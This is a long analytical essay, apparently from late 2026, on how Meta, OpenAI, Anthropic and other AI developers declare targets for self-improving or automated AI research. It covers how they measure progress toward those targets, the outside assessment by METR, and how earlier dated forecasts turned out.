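Meta has named a grander goal than OpenAI or Anthropic, with a vaguer timeline. On June 30, 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff that he was moving all the company's AI work into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In his memo, quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org* (Goldman, 2025), he wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and described the company's vision as "personal superintelligence for everyone". The organisation combined Meta's existing research and product teams with a new lab that would develop its next generation of models. Alexandr Wang, who had run the data-labelling company Scale AI, became chief AI officer, and Zuckerberg named 11 researchers hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

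### What Zuckerberg said in summer 2025

In an open letter on July 30, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight", a month after describing it as "coming into sight". According to VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg says developing superintelligence is now in sight*, he wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and that the improvement was "slow for now, but undeniable".

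He repeated these claims to investors the same day, in Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), and defined superintelligence as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way". This is a higher bar than Amodei's "powerful AI", and far higher than OpenAI's automated researcher, since a system that met it would be a better AI researcher than any human.

Futurism complained that Zuckerberg had declined to give specifics about the glimpses, but he did give investors one example. Teams at Meta had adapted Llama 4, its language model at the time, to build autonomous agents that helped improve the Facebook algorithm, which chooses what users see. Zuckerberg called this "fairly profound", but said it was happening in low volume and doubted that it had contributed much to the quarter's earnings.

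The example falls short of the claim that the system improves itself. The agents were improving Facebook's recommendations, which does not improve Llama. Self-improvement would require their work to go into the next version of the model that did the work. Meta also published no measurements of the gains, so outsiders could not tell how much the agents had done without help.

Self-improvement was still part of the lab's plans. When an analyst asked what technical obstacles Meta had to overcome in the next 24 months, Zuckerberg named self-improvement as "a very important area of research". He reasoned that an AI that learns only from people will struggle to become fundamentally smarter than they are, so it must eventually find a way to improve itself. He didn't want to go into detail about the research, but he said it called for the smallest group of people who could hold the whole problem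 in their heads, whereas hundreds or thousands could usefully work on Instagram's systems.

Zuckerberg set no date. He told investors that the most aggressive assumptions about AI progress had so far been the most accurate, and that he expected superintelligence to shape Meta's systems over "a few years" rather than a quarter or two. On the next call, in October 2025, he again gave no date and cited other people's timelines, which ranged from a few years to seven or longer (AllMind, *Q3 2025 Meta Platforms Inc Earnings Call*, 2025). He thought Meta should build computing capacity early to be ready if the optimists were right.

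Meta did not give a public measure of progress either, although Mark Shmulik, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, asked in July which markers would show people outside the company that it was on track. Zuckerberg listed things he would "look at internally": the quality of the lab's people and models, how fast Meta's other AI systems improved, and how much the new models contributed to that improvement. The last of these could be a decent measure of automated research if Meta published it with numbers.

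### From self-improvement to personal agents

By the following spring, the lab had released a model, Muse Spark. In his prepared remarks for Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg no longer mentioned AI systems improving themselves. He talked mainly about a personal agent, which would understand a user's goals and work "day and night" on them, and a business agent, which would help companies find and serve customers.

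Meta still had self-improvement as a goal, although those remarks alone could suggest it had dropped the idea. Ross Sandler of Barclays asked whether the lab would stay with consumer products or also pursue recursive self-improvement, as others were doing. Zuckerberg replied that the team had two main goals, agents and self-improvement. He said that models could still learn from people but would eventually have to improve themselves, and that companies unable to achieve this would not be leading labs. He called it "table stakes", meaning the minimum needed to compete. Pachocki gave much the same reason for OpenAI's pursuit of recursive self-improvement.

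This was arguably a stronger commitment than the one in 2025, when Zuckerberg described self-improvement as an important line of research. Now he said Meta could not have a leading product without it. He also thought people too readily conflated self-improvement with writing code. He called code "one ingredient" and said Meta was working on all the others, though he didn't list them.

Three months after his April answer about self-improvement, Zuckerberg did not raise the subject in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), and no analyst asked about it. He spent most of his remarks on three commercial opportunities: improving the existing apps and advertising, personal agents, and sales to businesses. The third was partly new. In April he had said that coding tools and an API, which lets other companies build on a model, were not Meta's primary focus. By July, Meta had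 launched an API, planned more coding tools, and was considering selling computing capacity directly. He ended by saying that Meta would distribute superintelligence widely "rather than centralizing" it.

In 2025 Zuckerberg cited agents improving the Facebook algorithm as a glimpse of self-improvement and evidence that superintelligence was on its way. Such work had grown by July 2026, when Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, reported that AI agents were evaluating content and testing changes to how the apps rank posts, and that the agents had produced more launches in the first half of the year. She presented this as a way to make engineers more productive, and it was a routine item in a report on recommendations. Routine work on recommendations is probably a better description of it than early self-improvement.

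Zuckerberg returned to self-improvement on August 10 in a 6,500-word letter. Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, considered its treatment of the subject the most novel part. Zuckerberg assumes that once models can improve themselves, every competitive lab will have to devote substantial computing power to the process or fall behind. He wants Meta, other labs and cloud providers to build enough capacity to do this and still direct the "significant majority" of AI towards individual people's goals. Heath described this as a proposal to outbuild the race rather than stop it.

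Someone could check this claim if a company published how it divides its computing power, but it would be hard to enforce. If the lab that devotes the most computing power to self-improvement pulls ahead, each lab has a reason to devote a little more than its rivals, and the share left for everyone else depends on every lab holding back.

Zuckerberg comes closest to giving a date in Meta's letter, *The Future is for Everyone*, where he writes that people will be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years". A year earlier, he told investors that superintelligence would shape Meta's systems within a few years. The implied date has therefore moved later, much as it did with Amodei's "one to two years".

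In the letter, Zuckerberg mainly argues that superintelligence is safest when everyone has it. He asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer and could win in court even when in the wrong, and then to imagine that both sides have one. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity and business. He also argues that "invention, not automation" will be AI's greatest contribution, and contrasts Meta with labs that want to automate office work.

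That contrast is awkward for a company that considers self-improvement essential. A model that designs its own successor has automated the work of AI researchers, even if it also helps people invent things. Giving everyone a personal agent would not give them that ability unless they also had the computing power to train a frontier model. Weston and Foerster, the Meta researchers who argued in 2025 for AI that improves itself together with people, proposed an approach that could avoid this problem, but Zuckerberg told investors in April that the models "will have to improve themselves".

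*Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reported that by October 2026 more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in August. Zuckerberg said in a statement that Muse and a new model, Muse Wonder, were major milestones towards personal superintelligence. He called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model". By his own account, Meta roughly kept to the schedule he gave in July 2025, when he said its next generation of models would push the frontier "in the next year or so".

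Coverage of the October call was about Meta's business. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg expected the agent to earn more per user than Meta's apps. A Chinese report on the call, *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (东方财富网, 2026), said he planned to make Muse's use of computing power ten times as efficient within a year.

In an interview that month (Cheeky Pint, 2026, *Muse Wonder*), Zuckerberg said Meta trains its models "end-to-end to be good personal agents". He said he informally tests Muse by seeing whether it can coach him in mixed martial arts, which requires it to extract images from the cameras in his gym and give him advice in the one-minute break between rounds. This task is hard and shows a good deal about what Meta now wants from its models, but it is very little evidence of whether they can do AI research.

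Meta's emphasis clearly moved from self-improvement to agents, but the available statements do not show that it gave up on self-improvement. Meta sells the agents, and Zuckerberg regards self-improvement as the way to keep making better ones.

### Other developers

Google DeepMind published better evidence than Meta but declared no comparable target. In May 2025 it released a white paper on AlphaEvolve, a system in which Google's Gemini language models propose changes to a computer program. An automatic test scores each version, and the best become the basis for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a better way to break up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

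Unlike Meta's Facebook agents, AlphaEvolve improved the process that produces its own underlying model. The white paper described the gains as moderate and the feedback loop as taking months. The method works only on problems whose solutions a computer can score, which excludes much of the judgement involved in choosing research. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said it remained to be seen whether the self-improvement loop could close without a person in it, and he set no deadline for this.

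Microsoft's stated goal is superintelligence with limited autonomy. In the November 2025 essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced a team that would build very capable AI to serve people, with uses such as medicine and clean energy. He contrasted this with an unbounded, highly autonomous system. Microsoft could reach its goal while people continued to run its AI research, so the goal is not a target for an automated AI researcher.

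xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has announced something broader. In August 2025 Musk invited people to help xAI build Macrohard, a "purely AI software company". Musk argued that AI should in principle be able to simulate a company like Microsoft, because such companies make no physical hardware themselves. If AI could do everything a software company does, it could presumably do much of the engineering at an AI lab. But Musk's announcement did not single out AI research, and a company could write and sell software without ever training a frontier model.

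Some start-ups focus entirely on one part of the loop. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who had worked on AI for chip design at Google, launched Ricursive Intelligence in December 2025. They want AI to design better chips, which would train better AI, which would then design the next chips. Self-improvement through hardware could be slower than through software because each generation of chips has to be manufactured, and Ord's point about generation time applies especially here.

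At Alibaba's Apsara conference in China in September 2025, chief executive Eddie Wu described a three-stage path to superintelligence, in which AI first learns from people, then assists them by acting on its own, and finally surpasses them by learning directly from the physical world and improving itself. Wu gave no year for the last stage, but said that by 2032 Alibaba's data centres would use ten times as much energy as in 2022.

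### Why a company might leave out the date

In April 2026, an analyst asked Zuckerberg how often Meta would release new products. He was reluctant to give dates because he did not want to share competitively sensitive information, cared more about quality than about hitting a particular date, and believed nobody knows exactly when novel research will succeed. He said he wanted an agent he would be willing to give to his mother.

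These are good reasons not to announce a product for a particular week, but they are less convincing for a capability that is years away. A target year reveals little to rivals about how a company plans to reach it, and OpenAI dealt with the uncertainty by publishing its dates and admitting that it might miss them.

A vague goal has other advantages that executives are less likely to mention. Nobody can show that the company has missed it, and almost any release can count as progress. When Zuckerberg called Muse a major milestone, there was no published list of milestones to check his claim against. He also told investors in April that the lab was "on track for our plan", but they had not seen a plan with dates for the capability. Meta could also shift its emphasis to agents, then add sales to businesses, without having to announce a change of target.

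There is also a reasonable argument for vague goals, because a public deadline gives a company a reason to hurry and may make it slower to stop if its models turn out to be dangerous. But if a company hasn't set a date, outsiders can't tell whether it has paused or fallen behind.

Companies that are vague about capability can be exact about things they control. Meta gave a year for its first one-gigawatt computing cluster and a deadline for making Muse more efficient, and Alibaba gave a date for its energy use. Companies can schedule chip orders and data centre construction, but not discoveries. OpenAI is unusual because it set a date for a capability as well.

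### The declarations side by side

The table uses the four elements of a declaration. For the companies below Meta, it covers only the statements described above.

| Company | Capability | Date | Measure and judge | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated research intern | September 2026 | Well-defined tasks, some worth a few days of skilled work; OpenAI judged | Target, declared met |
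| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | No test or outside judge named | Target |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI | Probably by mid-2028 if progress continues | A list of properties; no judge named | Forecast |
| Meta | Personal superintelligence | "In the next few years" | None published | Target without a firm date |
| Meta | Models that improve themselves | None | None published | Research goal, "table stakes" |
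| Google DeepMind | A self-improvement loop | None | Google's own figures for single improvements | Line of research |
| Microsoft | Humanist superintelligence | None | None | Undated target |
| xAI | A software company run by AI | None | None | Announced project |
| Ricursive Intelligence | AI that designs chips for better AI | None | None | Founding purpose |
| Alibaba | Superintelligence that improves itself | None | None | Undated target |

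## How a company shows that it has met its target

OpenAI is the only company so far to have set a date for an AI research capability and then announced that it had met the target. Its announcement, posted on September 6, 2026, included its evidence for the research intern. Most of that evidence is about how much OpenAI's researchers use AI agents. Less of it is about what the agents achieve, and very little is about tasks that would take a person "a few days", the most demanding part of OpenAI's definition.

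Anthropic has no such target, but in June it published similar figures, including some test results. In the autumn it also let METR study its research from inside the company, the closest either company has come to an outside check.

### OpenAI's evidence for the intern

OpenAI's best-known figure is 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was below the total human working time, so their use was growing very quickly. But running time is a poor measure of output. An agent that runs for eight hours without making progress adds four times as much to the total as one that does the same job properly in two hours.

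Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) correctly explains that the figure counts running time and leaves out discoveries, successful experiments and improvements to models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote in Fortune that the agents produced more than three days of "research output" for every day that people worked, which OpenAI had not claimed.

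OpenAI also reported its researchers' spending on AI, valued at the prices it charges customers. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The figures suggest that agents had become part of ordinary work, although heavy users probably account for much of the total. They are weak evidence that the work was worth the money, because OpenAI doesn't pay those prices itself.

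In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. This measure is closer to research than running time is, but OpenAI notes that its supply of computing power also grew significantly over the period. With more chips, researchers could have run more experiments even without agents. A pointless experiment also adds as much to the count as a well-designed one, and people may think less carefully about an experiment that takes no effort to set up.

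A drop in requests for help at OpenAI is more persuasive evidence, because nobody had to grade the agents to measure it. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical help, apparently without moving to another channel staffed by people. Researchers asked their colleagues for help less often, presumably because the agents' answers were good enough. But this evidence covers only troubleshooting, which is a small part of research.

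Finally, OpenAI measured whether agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. An AI classifier reviewed past sessions, estimated how long each task would take a person, and judged the outcome. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. However, more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human help. OpenAI also left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, and it is often hard to tell whether a long research task has succeeded. Leaving these sessions out could inflate the success rates if most of them were failures.

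### Does it amount to "a few days"?

The longest tasks OpenAI discussed in September would take a person four to eight hours. The company gave no example of an agent completing a task of several days.

OpenAI published clearer figures in a follow-up on November 18. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October, up from 13% in March. If a three-day task were three of these in a row, an agent would complete it without help about 4% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because an agent that copes with the first day of a project is more likely than average to cope with the second. Even so, an agent that completes only about a third of one-day tasks without help will usually need help with a three-day task.

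The definition allows for help, though, and sets no minimum success rate, so OpenAI's claim is probably true in a weak sense. Anthropic's example of Claude solving a two-to-three-day debugging problem shows that AI can do some tasks of this length, and OpenAI's agents are unlikely to be far behind. But OpenAI has not shown that its agents do such tasks reliably enough for a researcher to depend on them.

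The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Researchers also changed what they delegated during the year, so some of the rise in success rates may come from people learning which tasks to keep for themselves.

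### An illustration: what an agent-workday might be worth

Suppose an agent-workday is worth a fraction *q* of a human workday, and people produce as much as before. With 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, the organisation's output is 1 + 3.1*q* times what its people would produce alone. By October the average had risen to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, so the table includes that figure too. The values of *q* are invented because nobody has published a measurement.

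| Value of an agent-workday (*q*) | Total output at 3.1 agent-workdays | Total output at 5.7 agent-workdays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.31 | 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 2.55 | 3.85 |
| 1 | 4.10 | 6.70 |

OpenAI's August figure is thus compatible with a gain of 31% or of 155%. Kahn's phrase about research output is accurate only if the bottom row is. The true value could also be below the top row, since *q* is negative if supervising agents and correcting their work takes people more time than the agents save. In interviews for the November follow-up, OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop".

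In that follow-up, OpenAI tried to value the agents indirectly by asking 101 people what share of their team they would give up in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. That suggests they find agents very useful, but the choice was hypothetical and had no consequences for them.

### Anthropic's figures and tests

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative, because its method misses some of Claude's code and the remainder includes lines that other software generated automatically. But the figure only measures who wrote the code. If an engineer spends an hour explaining to Claude exactly what to write, and could have written it in an hour, the code still counts as Claude's even though the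 engineer saved no time.

The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the figure measures quantity over quality. Some of the extra code went into jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic had not assigned anyone to make them, so they were worth less to it than four years of an engineer's time.

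Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much a researcher's total output rises when they produce eight times as much code. All the economic models Kwa used gave a more than twofold gain from coding agents alone, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. The models assume that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code is now about as good as their own, which supports the assumption about quality but not the one about concision.

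In March, Anthropic asked 130 employees in its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have with no AI. It told them to consider only projects they would have worked on anyway, so that extra jobs would not count. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took about 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. METR (2026) had also concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence, citing the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

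Anthropic's tests are better evidence than its counts and surveys, but each covers a narrow piece of research. In one test, Anthropic gives every new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to speed up the code as much as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. Because the task stays the same and the score is based on running time, the results are good evidence that Claude has become much better at optimising code. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that real training runs have not become 52 times faster. Google's AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% when it improved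 code that was already in serious use.

The safety experiment gave agents more freedom, letting them design every experiment themselves. Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two people closed 23%. The gap ran from the performance of a weak supervising model alone to that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, or 100 agent-workdays, which is roughly ten times the 80 or so hours that two people would work in a week, though the agents still cost little to run. People supplied the scoring rules, and a problem with a numerical score is ideal for agents because they can try many ideas and keep whatever raises the score.

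Anthropic tested research judgement more directly, using sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem. It found 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025.

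Those were moments when the researcher had done badly, so the comparison favoured the AI, as Anthropic acknowledges. To check that the judge was not simply biased towards Claude, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well. There, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A model that scored 64% on the weak choices and 20% on the good ones would beat the researcher more often than not only if over two thirds of the researcher's choices were weak. Claude could still be useful as a second opinion, but deciding when to listen to it would itself require research judgement.

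### An illustration: Amdahl's law

Even if these gains are real, the company as a whole doesn't gain as much. Suppose AI makes 70% of the work on a research project ten times faster and leaves the other 30% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 37, with 7 days for the first part and 30 for the rest, so it is only 2.7 times as fast. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 30 days and be 3.3 times as fast.

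Under Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. For research to become ten times faster, the tasks that AI does not speed up must make up less than a tenth of the original work, however much faster the other tasks become.

Both companies have seen signs of this. Anthropic has a backlog of code to review and far more ideas than its staff can pursue. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and thinks computing power may also become a tighter limit.

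Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagree widely about how much faster people would have to work for AI progress as a whole to double in speed. Anthropic estimated that this would require a productivity gain about ten times the one it observed, which implies that its staff would have to work around 40 times as fast. Redwood's blog post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at about five times. If that is right, and Anthropic's staff really were four times as productive, the company would have been most of the way to that doubling by March.

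### The company as its own examiner

The weakness of the September announcement is that OpenAI, as Gear Live (2026) put it, "set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements, and published the grade." That doesn't make the grade wrong, and OpenAI volunteered several facts that weaken its case, including the frequent interventions and the minimal share of high-level planning in its agents' output. But outsiders can't rerun the measurements, and they don't know which others OpenAI made but didn't publish.

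AI systems also did some of the grading. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether its agents had succeeded, and Anthropic used Claude. Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks in May, as graded by Claude, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. A grader that shares the agent's blind spots will approve the mistakes they cause. Anthropic's check on the 127 good choices was a sensible precaution, but it covered only one test.

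In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies regularly report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how they divide their computing power. For the first measure, Anthropic used Epoch AI's 0-to-5 automation scale. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and Slack messages for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated the level of automation.

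By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, weighted by the time people would spend on it, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means level 4 on the scale, where people only supervise. Claude had not reached level 5 in any of the work. This is probably the best published measure for judging OpenAI's 2028 target, because level 4 across nearly all research would closely match OpenAI's description of an automated researcher. It covers the whole range of the work and uses a scale that an outside organisation devised, but its weakness is that Claude did the rating.

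Self-grading can also make progress look too small. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. In a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR saw the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Describing 1.97 as less than two is accurate but misleading, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A company may want to round down when a high number would cause alarm, even if it would round up when announcing a success.

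### What outsiders have measured

METR's work at Anthropic is the most thorough outside study so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked there for eleven weeks from August to October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

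METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR roughly guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. Nobody has claimed that Anthropic's staff work anything like 40 times as fast, so this result favours Redwood Research's view of how much productivity it takes to double progress.

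The estimate depends heavily on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. The finding also applies only to well-specified tasks. AP (2026) left out this qualification when it opened its report by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

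A more serious problem for anyone who wants to check the result is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. METR could say where its conclusions depended on the redacted evidence, but readers have to trust its judgement of that evidence. One reason to trust it is that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), so it was not looking to confirm what it already believed.

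The most relevant finding for OpenAI's 2028 target is that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers, according to Globaia's summary of the study. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". A company can therefore double its pace without an automated researcher, so faster progress alone would not prove that OpenAI had built one.

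Using public data, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures of AI capability it examined. The acceleration apparently began at about the time that reasoning models appeared in 2024. These models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, so the timing suggests that a new training method, rather than AI doing research, caused much of the initial acceleration. Epoch AI warns that its measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and training works especially well.

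A controlled experiment would be the best way to isolate the effect of AI, but such experiments are becoming difficult to run. METR used to give programmers real tasks and randomly decide whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reported that developers were increasingly refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who still took part were probably those whom AI helped least. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up, and it could no longer reliably measure how long a task took when a developer was running several agents at once. METR thinks AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

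Tests of the models have a similar problem. METR reported that Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours (two working days), which was near the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure. By November, METR was reporting that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The 2028 target is for whole projects, which usually take longer than two days.

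### What an outside test in 2028 would need

To test whether it has met its target, OpenAI would first need to publish a definition of an automated researcher before it knows the results. For example, the system might have to complete at least half of a set of projects that would each take a skilled researcher three months. It would work from one-page briefs, with no more than an hour of human supervision a week. These numbers are arbitrary, but a definition like this would specify how large a project has to be, how often the system has to succeed and how much help people may give.

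Examiners from outside OpenAI should choose the projects. The projects should resemble OpenAI's real research, and their answers should be unpublished, since a model may have learned published ones in training. Some projects should have no numerical score, because agents do best when there is one. Some should be about alignment, which OpenAI expects its automated researcher to advance along with deep learning. The examiners should fix the list in advance and count every attempt, including those that end without a clear result. Otherwise OpenAI could raise the success rate by choosing easier projects, as its researchers may have done unintentionally in 2026.

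This would be expensive. The examiners would need five years of skilled labour to find out how long people take on 20 three-month projects. Even then, 10 successes out of 20 would be consistent with a true success rate of about 30% to 70%. Asking experts to estimate the human time would be much cheaper, though less reliable.

The test would also need a comparison. Few researchers would agree to work without AI, so the examiners could randomly assign each project either to the automated researcher under light supervision or to a team of people using the same AI and the same amount of computing power. If the teams did far better, people would still be contributing something essential.

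Experts from outside the company should judge the results without knowing who or what produced them. They could check a proposed improvement to a model by using it in a training run, as Hugging Face did with each change to SmolLM3. Even work that looks finished needs careful checking. OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. OpenAI could hardly publish its training methods in the same way, so the outside experts would have to judge them inside the company.

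METR's arrangement with Anthropic is a good starting point, particularly because METR can disclose when a conclusion depends on redacted evidence. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models. Examiners of the 2028 target would need to run the system themselves and publish the number of successes, failures and interventions without needing the company's permission, though they could keep the details of the research secret. Academics who have proposed standard measures of research automation suggest something similar: companies would show the most sensitive data only to auditors or key government officials.

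Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to what its internal risk teams have. OpenAI has not announced an outside examination of its 2028 target. If human teams need three months for each project, the examiners would have to begin by the end of 2027 to reach a verdict in March 2028.

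## How earlier dated statements turned out

OpenAI's automated researcher does not exist yet, but earlier statements by the same companies give some idea of how reliable their dates are. Of the five well-known statements in this table, one came true, one did not, one is too vague to judge, and two are still open but will probably not come true.

| Statement | Due | Judge | Outcome by December 2026 |
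|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023: build an automated alignment researcher and use it to solve superintelligence alignment | July 2027 | The machine learning and safety community | Open, very unlikely |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025: AI that works as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | None named | Undecidable, probably some months late |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | None named | Miss, though nearly true at Anthropic |
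| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI | Early 2027 | None named | Open, unlikely |
| OpenAI, October 2025: AI research interns | September 2026 | OpenAI | Hit, by OpenAI's own measurements |

Five statements are a small sample, and people remember these because they were bold. Still, nothing on the list arrived earlier than the company said it would.

### OpenAI's alignment researcher

The 2023 goal is the closest precursor to the March 2028 target. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, that would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI wanted to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, so it needed the automated researcher well before July 2027.

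OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and admitted that it might fail. It also set a better test than it has set for 2028. In a footnote, it said that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. This test relies on the judgment of people outside OpenAI, although it is hard to determine what a whole community thinks.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never delivered this.

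OpenAI could in theory still meet its 2023 goal without the team, but its current plans suggest that it has in effect postponed the goal without announcing it. It wants its automated researcher to advance alignment, and it aims to build that researcher by March 2028, eight months after the date by which it had hoped to meet the goal.

### AI that writes the code

At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He didn't say whose code he meant.

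The strongest evidence for Amodei's forecast comes from Anthropic itself, where Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, eight months after the deadline. In a footnote, Anthropic adds that its leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but that they also count scripts and experimental code. So even Anthropic could claim 90% only on the more generous count, and there is little reason to think the rest of the software industry was ahead of it. The forecast was wrong about code in general. But Anthropic's share had been in the low single digits in early 2025, so Amodei was closer to the truth than anyone who dismissed his forecast as absurd.

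Zuckerberg's statement is harder to score because it is hedged so heavily that almost any good coding agent would satisfy it. On Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2025, he said that "probably in 2025" Meta and other companies would have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of midlevel engineer".

Anthropic's account of how its engineers progress provides a stricter test of Zuckerberg's statement. Beginners carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. More experienced engineers are given a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and choose the method themselves. The most senior engineers decide what the team should work on. A mid-level engineer plausibly belongs in the middle group. Claude's success rate on open-ended problems of that kind, as graded by Claude, was about 26% towards the end of 2025 and rose to 76% by May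 2026. By this standard, which Zuckerberg never agreed to, he was a few months early.

### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic forecast that powerful AI would emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027", and that period is now arriving. The forecast is easier to score than most of its kind because Anthropic listed four properties that such a system would have.

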